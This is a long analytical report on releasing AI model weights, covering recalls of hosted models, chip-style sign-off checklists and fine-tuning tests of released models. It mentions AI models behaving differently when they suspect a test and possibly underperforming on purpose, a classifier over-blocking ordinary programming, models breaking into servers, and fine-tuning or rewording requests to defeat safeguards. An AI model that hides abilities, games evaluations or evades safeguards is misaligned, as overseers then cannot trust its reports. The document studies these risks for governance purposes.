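The government restored access in steps. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to go back to a set of US organisations that the Commerce Department's letter called "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This version presumably came back first because the government could see exactly who would use it. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and users had the model again on 1 July.

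By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

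If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order would have achieved very little. The company could have closed its download page on 12 June, but people would already have had three days to copy the files, and anyone with a copy could have switched off the new classifier.

Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for nineteen days without warning, and some had probably built products on it. With their own copies, they could have kept working. Any government that can give a developer orders can have it withdraw a model, for good reasons or bad ones. Someone deciding how to release a model should therefore treat the ability to withdraw it as a risk to users as well as a protection for the public.

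### Models that outlived their withdrawal

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, in April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it from its official pages within hours. *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, from 404 Media, reports that the team had missed a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or otherwise harmful output. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process. Microsoft required the test before release, but its researchers were able to publish the models without it.

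Within a few hours, several people had downloaded the files, which they soon reposted on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, put the largest version on its service at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it there. More than two years later, the model still has users. Hugging Face's page *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, archived in July 2026, listed 9,808 downloads of one copy in a month. In May of that year, Featherless still offered the model to its customers (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024).

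Download counts are a rough measure of use, because one automated system may fetch the same files many times and a single download can serve thousands of people. Still, nearly 10,000 downloads a month is a lot for a model that its maker tried to delete on the day it was released. The model might well have passed the toxicity test, in which case the failed withdrawal did no harm.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, was apparently removed from Hugging Face for a more serious reason. A group of AI safety experts had been asking companies why they supported models that people used to make sexual images of children. In a 2024 article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the group reported that the model had disappeared, seemingly in response to their questions. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such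 material.

Anyone who wanted the model could still find it. When a user called aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page gave an error, somebody replied with the address of an identical copy. In January 2025, Hugging Face showed a figure of 2.98 million beside that copy, apparently its downloads over the previous month. The figure had risen to 3.77 million by April and was 2.36 million in November. A great many people clearly didn't give up when the original page vanished, though these figures don't measure how many did.

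A host that announces a removal in advance may encourage copying. The model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, many of which were used to make sexual images without consent. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and 404 Media found about 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people were still looking for deleted models and uploading them again.

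In theory, an open-weight developer can also enforce its licence against individual users. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how weak this is in practice. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. A licence has the most effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

Theft of the weights is worse than an open release in some respects. If the thief posts them publicly, the result is much like an open release that the developer didn't choose, and the developer can ask hosts to take the files down. If the thief keeps them private, the developer has no page to take down and may not even know that a copy exists. The public also gets none of the benefits of an open release, such as independent research on the model. At every hosted level, a developer can fully withdraw a model only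 if nobody has taken the weights, so anyone judging a decision to keep a dangerous model hosted should also look at how well the developer protects the files.

### What can reduce use without a recall

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Released copies can't be recalled, but the harm a model does also depends on how many people use it and for what, and both can change.

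Removing a model from its main host deters casual users, partly because software that fetches it from the old address stops working. Some of these users will switch to whatever model is easy to find, but one user, aki0327, needed only one forum post to get the address of a copy.

The cost of hardware is a stronger barrier for the largest models. The Beijing company Moonshot AI first offered its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights) and that its licence lets people modify and fine-tune it. According to a user's post on Hugging Face, the files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and eight Nvidia B300 processors are among the smallest setups that can run them. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a page for customers of the computer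 maker Dell, lists only one type of server as compatible.

The files fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and by early August a private user had uploaded another full copy to Hugging Face.

People without a suitable server can rent the model from someone who has one. Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) was online the day after the weights came out. Hardware costs push most users towards hosting companies, which can watch requests and block accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. This restores some control, though the hosts have it rather than Moonshot. Each host sets its own rules, and a user blocked by one can try another. The hardware barrier will also fall as processors become cheaper and people make compressed versions of the model, which Solaiman and colleagues note need less computing power but may perform worse.

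It matters who can run K3 because of what the model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it while it was still only hosted, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were released. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. In a second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did in about half the cases.

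The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected networks. But K3 may be more useful to a criminal than the comparison suggests. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do. Someone who can't get past the American safeguards might prefer K3, even though it is weaker. On 27 July, Moonshot lost the ability to strengthen K3's safeguards for every user.

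Newer models also draw people away from old ones. DeepInfra, a hosting company, replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 "due to low usage" and now redirects requests for it to a later image generator, according to its page *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*. Newer language models overtake old ones even faster. UK AISI and CAISI describe GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, and K3 beat it in July.

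Replacing an old model with a better one makes the old model's flaws less important, but it does not necessarily make the public safer, because the better model is also more useful to attackers. Replacement is also least effective with the people who cause the most concern. For example, someone who keeps an old image generator because it makes pictures that newer ones refuse to make has no reason to switch.

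### What a hosted release leaves behind

A hosted release is only partly reversible. Withdrawal stops a model from giving new answers, but users keep the old ones. In the June case, if someone used Fable 5 on 10 June to find a weakness in a bank's software, that person still knew about it on 13 June. Similarly, OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but could not undo the conversations in which the update had encouraged users to harm themselves. Thirty days of stored data, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot offer, may help investigators find out what happened.

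Developers can also copy some of a stronger model's ability by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale, and that it can bring their models within a few months of the leading American ones, though not level with them. Many of these companies then publish their models' weights. Some of a hosted model's ability may therefore end up in files that nobody can recall, although its own weights never left the server.

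Anthropic competes with these companies, so its estimate is not neutral. The Decoder has raised the possibility that K3 trails American models by so much in cyberattacks because Moonshot trained it on their output. This is plausible, because a model that refuses to write attack code gives a model trained on its output few examples to learn from, but it remains a hypothesis.

Even without distillation, withdrawing a hosted model may keep its capabilities out of reach for only a few months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes UK AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The current gap is a little longer for extended simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the overall gap was six to ten months. So a developer that permanently withdraws a model because of its hacking skills should expect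 a downloadable model with similar skills within a year. The delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses such a model would find.

### Buyers cannot copy a chip

Chipmakers have an advantage over developers who release model weights, because chip buyers can't make more chips. Once Raspberry Pi stopped making the A2 version of the RP2350, the number of A2 chips could only go down. OpenAI can count downloads of gpt-oss-120b, but it can't know how many copies exist.

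A partial recall is less effective for model weights than for chips, because people can make new copies from any that remain. Suppose a company has sold 500,000 faulty chips and gets back 499,000. The remaining thousand may still cause trouble, but there will never be more than a thousand. If 499,000 of 500,000 people delete their copies of a model, any one of the others can put it back online, and there may soon be as many copies as before. Deleting weights therefore achieves little unless nearly everyone takes part, including the people with the most reason to refuse.

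Makers do lose track of chips. Anthropic complains of "rampant smuggling" of AI processors into China, and wants the US government to stop their sale there, mainly to hold back the training of new models. But smugglers have to obtain each processor separately, and a buyer needs eight to run K3. The supply of processors thus limits how many people can run a very large model, even after its weights are public. It does not limit the use of small models in this way. Solaiman and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, derived from DeepSeek's R1, that runs on a personal computer.

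## Writing the conditions for release

A developer's conditions for publishing weights have to catch problems that a chipmaker could fix in the next stepping (revision of the chip). Chip teams have had decades to learn how to write such conditions. Most keep theirs private, but OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, publishes its checklists, test plans and the names of the engineers who signed off.

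### How OpenTitan decides that a block is finished

OpenTitan divides a chip into blocks and moves each block through two series of stages. The design stages run from D0, when engineers are still writing the code, to D3, when they have added every feature and fixed the bugs. The verification stages, V0 to V3, track the testing. The engineers who maintain a block propose moving it up a stage, and other engineers can challenge the proposal.

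To reach V1, the team has to write a verification plan that lists the tests for each feature and the situations that should occur during those tests. The block's designer reviews the plan with other verification engineers, a software engineer, the chip's architect and a security architect. This is probably the most valuable review, because a feature missing from the plan is likely to be missing from every later measurement too.

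The targets for the later stages appear in the *Signoff Checklist* of Open Se Cura, a Google chip project. The checklist is an older copy of OpenTitan's.

| Condition | To reach V2 | To reach V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Functional coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Nightly random tests | 90% pass | 100% pass, for at least a week |
| Formal properties | 90% proved | 100% proved |
| Known bugs | Serious ones closed, causes of the rest found | All closed |

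Code coverage is the share of the design code that the tests have run. Functional coverage is the share of the planned situations that have occurred during testing. A team needs both, because tests can run every line of a block without ever filling its input buffer.

Most of the tests use random inputs within set limits. OpenTitan suggests starting with 100 runs of each test a night, all with different inputs. The week without a failure is a simple check on the trend of newly found bugs. Many chip teams plot the number of new bugs per week and want it to fall before tapeout. A fall is encouraging only if the testing effort stays the same, since less testing also finds fewer bugs.

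Simulation can only try examples. A formal tool tries either to prove that a property holds for every possible input or to find an input that breaks it. Sometimes it can do neither in a reasonable time. The property then remains undetermined, and the block can't reach V3 until someone resolves it.

The team also ranks bugs from P0, the most urgent, to P3. Before V2, it has to close every P0 and P1 bug. It may fix the others later, but must know by then what causes them. This rule is sensible because a bug with minor symptoms can have a serious cause.

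These conditions mostly concern the design code. Engineers do the final timing and layout checks on the whole chip. For timing, software adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and checks that the signal arrives before the next clock tick, even when the chip is hot or its voltage is low. The timing and layout checks each produce a list of violations, and the team must fix each one or record why it is acceptable.

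### One feature from requirement to signature

One of OpenTitan's blocks calculates HMAC codes. An HMAC code is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the same key can use it to check that nobody has altered the message. OpenTitan's *HMAC HWIP Technical Specification* requires the block to let software save its progress on a message and restore it later, because software may need to pause a long message to work on another.

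In OpenTitan's *hmac testplan*, this requirement becomes an item called save_and_restore. Six tests exercise the feature at random while they do other work, such as processing messages of up to 10,000 bytes. They may pause and continue a message without saving it, save and restore the same message, or switch between different ones. The team compares the block's answers with those of a separate software model, which it checks against published examples from standards bodies.

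The plan also has a coverage item that records which of these three cases occurred with each of the block's three output lengths, nine combinations in all. Suppose the tests never happen to switch messages while using the longest output. All six tests would pass, but coverage would be eight out of nine, and an engineer would have to run more tests or write a new one for the missing case.

OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist* then covers the feature under broader items, such as "all tests passing" and "functional coverage at 100%". The coverage entry points to a record of the results. Two reviewers, listed as mvelay and rswarbrick, signed the verification part on 3 April 2025.

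They may not have signed before tapeout. The block was part of Earl Grey 1.0.0, and OpenTitan tested a release candidate of that chip in August 2024. The signatures may belong to a later revision of the block. Anyone judging a release decision from such a record should compare the dates, because a signature added after the decision can't have informed it.

In the same checklist, the team waived a check on signals that cross between parts of the chip with different clocks, because it could not run the check on a single block, and left it to the sign-off of the whole chip. This is a good waiver because it gives a reason and assigns the check to a specific stage. A waiver for an automated check of the block's registers is weaker because it doesn't specify when the check will be done: "Revisit later. Tool setup in progress."

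The older checklist requires a team to close every bug before V3. The HMAC team marked this item "Done" and noted that none of the issues still open had to be closed for verification to be complete. That decision may have been reasonable, but it is a waiver recorded as a pass, and anyone reading only the results column would miss it.

### What full coverage misses

OpenTitan's coverage report *Line Coverage for Module : hmac* shows that the tests ran all 115 lines in the block's main module. This is a good result, but it covers only code that exists. If the designers forgot a feature, there are no lines for it, and the figure is still 100%. A line can also run and produce a wrong result that no test checks.

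Functional coverage has a similar weakness, because it measures the tests against the plan. The HMAC block has a command that erases secrets by overwriting the key and intermediate results with a value that the software supplies. One random test can send this command at four moments, for example before the key arrives or during a calculation. But the plan has no coverage item for the command, so functional coverage could reach 100% even if the test missed one of the four moments.

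OpenTitan had other ways to catch a fault here. A software test in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* checks that the supplied value has replaced the old result after an erasure. In December 2024, Velay (2024), in *[hmac,dv] Wipe secret assertions*, added assertions (automatic checks inside the design code) to confirm that the command overwrites the key and several other values. The same change corrected the documentation's description of what the command clears from "the internal variables" to "some internal variables". The command doesn't clear the buffer for incoming messages, for instance. The old wording arguably promised too much, and a coverage figure could not have shown that.

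A percentage also depends on what the team decides to count. Engineers can exclude code they believe no input can reach. They have to recheck these exclusions before a block passes its security stage, because a fault forced on the chip from outside may trigger code that normal operation never reaches.

The HMAC block has little protection against such attacks. Its specification states this and directs users who need more to another block or to software. So the block can meet every coverage target and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that defeated the RP2350's security settings. The verification team did nothing wrong, because resistance to forced faults was never a requirement and so was not in the plan.

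Siemens points out in its account of the 2026 survey that full coverage of every block doesn't guarantee a working chip either. If nobody planned to test an interaction between blocks, leaving it untested doesn't lower the coverage figure. OpenTitan's rules allow for this by sending the block back to an earlier stage and requiring a new sign-off when someone finds a bug while testing the whole chip or writing software for it.

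### How AI companies state their conditions

Large AI developers start from the harm they want to prevent, not from a list of features. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers separated by capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has to reconsider whether its safeguards are sufficient.

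For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it can give a person with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI can't test this by letting novices build a weapon, so it uses substitute tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. It also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. The final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it documents its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

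This resembles the path of save_and_restore from requirement to signature, up to the test score. If all nine combinations have occurred and the block's outputs were right, an engineer knows that the feature worked in each of them. But a high score on biology questions doesn't show whether a novice could make the weapon, which takes laboratory work as well as knowledge.

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps the condition from loosening whenever another company publishes a stronger model. But it doesn't measure marginal risk, because a novice in 2026 already has much better tools than in 2021. Someone deciding whether to release weights needs to know both how dangerous the model is and how much it adds to what people can already download.

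Anthropic has similar thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a level Anthropic calls CB-1. The company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

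When a hosted model crosses a threshold, then, the developer can add safeguards instead of refusing to release it. This works much less well for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. For example, OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may deal with harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections, better than tests beforehand. That plan is workable for a hosted model, but it would leave a weight release with no condition for this risk.

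Outside evaluators can't remove the need for judgment. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It relied partly on test results and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. The verdict seems honest, but a release manager can't record it as a simple pass or fail.

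Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons for such changes, since the first version of a threshold is often vague, but a reader should still check whether a threshold moved shortly before a model would have crossed it. OpenAI makes this easier to check by committing to publish important changes to its framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

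### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to explain why a team's tests are enough, whereas a checklist can show only that the team ran every planned test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) proposes adopting the method for advanced models and cites its use in aviation and nuclear power.

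Anthropic's risk report has this general form. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed. Four weaker claims support it, including that such misalignment is "unlikely" given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and "somewhat unlikely" given the training methods it used.

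Laying out the argument like this lets a critic attack a particular step. Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong argument, but only if they don't all share the same flaw. If models had learned to hide their aims during tests, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current one could be misleading. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

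OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover training runs, which is sensible because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers before they were released.

Publishing a model's weights also makes a safety case harder to write, because the case has to name the context in which the system is safe. An aircraft maker can specify the runways, weather and maintenance for which its safety case holds. The developer of an open-weight model can describe the uses it expects but cannot confine people to them. Its safety case therefore has to hold for hostile users who run the model on their own computers, and for versions they have modified.

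### Which conditions anyone can check

Chip sign-off also involves judgment, as the open bugs in the HMAC block show, but far more of it consists of results that another engineer could reproduce.

| Condition | What can be checked | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chip: full functional coverage | Whether each planned situation occurred | Whether the plan includes everything important |
| Chip: timing | Whether every signal arrives on time in the calculation | Whether the assumed temperatures and voltages match real use |
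| Chip: bugs left open | How many there are and how the team ranked them | Whether customers can live with them |
| Model: below a capability threshold | Scores on the chosen tests | Whether those scores reflect real danger |
| Model: safeguards work | How many known attacks they stop | Whether someone will find a new attack |
| Model: remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the company wrote down its reasons | Whether the reasons are good enough |

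Each condition should keep the test result separate from the judgment about it. "The model poses no serious biological risk" presents an opinion as if it were a test result. It would be better to record the score, the limit the team set beforehand, and the name and reasoning of the person who judged the risk acceptable.

### Why a model can't have an HMAC-style plan

The HMAC team could write its plan because it had a specification, which set the three output lengths the block had to produce and how long the key could be. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general language model. The developer trains it on an enormous range of text and discovers much of what it can do afterwards. A document describing the desired behaviour can help, but an instruction to be helpful and avoid serious harm doesn't define a right answer to every request.

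The most important conditions for a weight release also concern what the model can't do, which is harder to show than what it can do. An engineer who sees the HMAC block restore a message correctly has seen the feature work, but a model that fails to write an attack program may lack the ability or may have been given the wrong prompt. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

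Engineers can't test every possible input to a chip block, just as nobody can test every input to a model. Even the messages of exactly 10,000 bytes are too many to test. But engineers know how the HMAC block works inside, so they know which inputs are likely to cause trouble. One of its tests, for example, uses messages one byte longer than a multiple of 64 to stress the block's internal data path. A few well-chosen lengths can stand for many others because the same circuit handles them in the same way.

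Researchers don't understand language models well enough to choose examples like this. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and comply with it in another, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5. A developer could test all 6,000 combinations of 20 dangerous topics, 30 languages and 10 ways to disguise a request, and truthfully report 100% coverage. An attacker could still get through with a disguise that wasn't among the 10 tested.

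The eventual uses are just as hard to predict. People who download a model will connect it to search engines, programming tools and other models, so here too the combination can fail even if every part passes its tests. A chip company decides which blocks go into its product, but an open-weight developer doesn't know what other people will build with its model. OpenAI notes that improvements in the software around a model make its abilities more uncertain. The developer can test the model in a few popular agent programs, which let it carry out tasks on a computer, but these will be only a small sample of the software people use with it.

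### Models that suspect a test

A language model that can recognise a test may behave differently in testing than in use, whereas a circuit gives the same answer in both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

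This doesn't mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's finding that in 43% of its automated audits, signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 were connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside the tests, or by how much.

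A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better and so look safer than it is. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities. For a weight release, hidden ability is probably the greater concern, since people who download the model can retrain its behaviour and then use whatever abilities it has. Mythos 5.2 is not an open-weight model, but there is no obvious reason why open-weight models would not learn to recognise tests too.

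It is better to require that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it than to require that it never suspects a test, which would be unrealistic. This condition is based on what cheema calls evaluation invariance. Testers can give the model the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and compare the results. Matching results are some evidence of invariance, but a model that recognised both versions as tests would also pass.

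### A specimen checklist for a weight release

The list below adapts chip practice to published weights. A developer would have to set its own limits for each test before seeing the results. "Release body" means the person or group with the power to refuse, and "nobody" means the developer has to change the model, gather better evidence or keep the weights private.

The list allows fewer waivers than a chip team would, because a weight release has no equivalent of the last stage in OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*. In that stage, engineers test the first samples, document errata and finish any remaining fixes.

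The full list would be excessive for a small model with modest abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, starts with cheap preliminary tests. A small developer could do the same, and run the expensive tests of dangerous abilities only if the model scores high enough on the cheap ones.

| Item | Evidence required | Failing result | Who may waive |
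|---|---|---|---|
| Same files | Digital fingerprints of the tested files and the files for release | Any difference | Nobody |
| Plan written first | Dated list of threats, tests and limits, reviewed by someone outside the training team | No plan, or a limit loosened after the results came in | Nobody |
| Planned tests run | Complete logs, including abandoned runs | A planned test is missing | Release body, but not for tests of severe harm |
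| Dangerous abilities | Test scores with refusals removed, and attempts by experts | A score over the limit, or evidence too weak to rule out a crossed threshold | Nobody |
| Altered copies | The same tests after worst-case fine-tuning | As above | Nobody |
| Whole systems | Tests of the model in widely used agent programs | A severe failure that tests of the model alone didn't reveal | Nobody |
| Test recognition | The same tasks with strong and weak signs of a test | A larger difference than the plan allows | Release body, after an outside review |
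| Open problems | List with the severity and cause of each | A severe problem is open, or a cause is unknown | Release body, for minor problems only, with published reasons |
| Safety case | Written argument and the conditions that would undermine it | The argument depends on monitoring, removable filters or later updates | Nobody |
| Control of publication | Record of which accounts can upload the weights | Someone can publish them without the recorded sign-off | Nobody |

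## Testing what others could make from the weights

A chip buyer gets the circuit that the engineers tested, but someone who downloads a model's weights can change any of them. A gate that tests only the published version therefore doesn't test the many other versions that people will later make from it.

Many of the changes are harmless. People compress models to run them on cheaper computers, merge two models, or fine-tune them on their own documents. But Casper and colleagues report that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, that is useful evidence about what ordinary users can get from the model, but no evidence about what people can get after removing the refusals.

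A developer can't test every model that others could make from its weights, but it can use worst-case fine-tuning to try to make the most dangerous one, then test that. Chip engineers similarly check a circuit's timing at high temperature and low voltage, because a chip that works under those conditions should also work under milder ones. The reasoning is weaker for models because nobody knows which change would make a given model most dangerous, whereas engineers know which conditions slow a circuit down. Worst-case fine-tuning therefore gives only a lower bound on how dangerous others could make the model.

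Few developers run even this kind of test. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so before release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss twice in 2025, the second time for extra safety tests that Altman announced in July. On 5 August, it published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of the worst that others could do with the weights. In it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a key flaw of the usual refusal tests is that they cover only the released version.

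OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker in two fields, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the risk that a model speeds up AI research, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to bring it there.

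The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. The team then trained it further in each field, with tools such as a web browser. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

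| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that people rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
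| Average of four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

On the long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. A version altered to stop refusing beat the human experts, who had scored about 20%, so testing only the released model would have missed this ability. The altered version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

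Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. After training on 264 hacking puzzles, it did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The team also tried several other ways to raise the model's score, and none added more than four percentage points.

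Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of models people could already download, but did not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The study is a good model for other developers, mainly because OpenAI used its own best training methods against its own product. It also has several weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The training sets were small and covered the two fields unevenly. For instance, they included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were basic, and most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks. The team also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the exact files OpenAI published. The two were probably very similar, but a strict gate would require testing the published files.

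The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven, because the team altered only gpt-oss. It therefore understates what an attacker could do with the other models and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. For a release decision, that is the safer error. The team also compared gpt-oss with the other models before any retraining and without a browser. On most of the tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss.

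The comparison with o3 needs more caution. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals in biology to represent what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a dangerous request into parts that look harmless. But OpenAI could monitor and block o3's users, so the same score understates the danger an open-weight model adds.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

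A year later, Thinking Machines, which offers a model fine-tuning service, made a similar assessment of its model Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) dates the release to 15 July 2026 and describes a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of internal tests. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model could put its knowledge to practical use. The second covered more general misuse, in conversation and when the model was using tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything on a sensitive topic would get a perfect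 score. On all three sets, the model's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the models to help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. None reported a capability that would meaningfully increase the danger beyond that of existing open-weight models, and none that assessed safeguards reported that they were meaningfully weaker.

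Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests. The altered models gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights would probably not add significant danger beyond that of models people could already download.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's in two respects. OpenAI removed the refusals and then trained the model to be better at biology and hacking, whereas Thinking Machines describes only removing the refusals. We therefore don't know how much a well-funded group could add through such training, which matters because the company promotes the model as easy to customise. The post also gives no scores, so a reader can't tell whether Inkling was just below the strongest open-weight models or far behind them. However, Thinking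 Machines used more outside testers and covered more kinds of harm.

The company also considered whether Inkling could make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, even if it scored no higher than other models. This was sensible, because a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment may help a novice more than one that needs an accurate written description, even if both do equally well on a written exam.

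### Is "no worse than what is out there" a good standard?

Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. The argument for this standard is that if a stronger model is already available to download, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a model they might have preferred.

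But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best downloadable one on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases in a row could each add four points and pass, together raising the level by forty points. The same rule would block a forty-point increase in a single release. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't carry open-weight models to a high or critical level.

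A supporter of the standard can reply that a developer controls only its own release. If nine other companies have already raised the level by thirty-six points, the tenth prevents very little by holding back. Thinking Machines makes the related point that defenders already have to deal with models at least as strong as Inkling. A gradual rise may even be safer than a sudden jump, because it gives people time to prepare.

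This reply is stronger in some fields than in others. Software companies can use a new model to find and repair flaws, so a slow rise in hacking ability gives them a chance to keep up. Defenders may not have that chance in biology. In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic disputed the view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against that virus would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If it is right, ten small increases in biological capability would be nearly as bad as one large increase.

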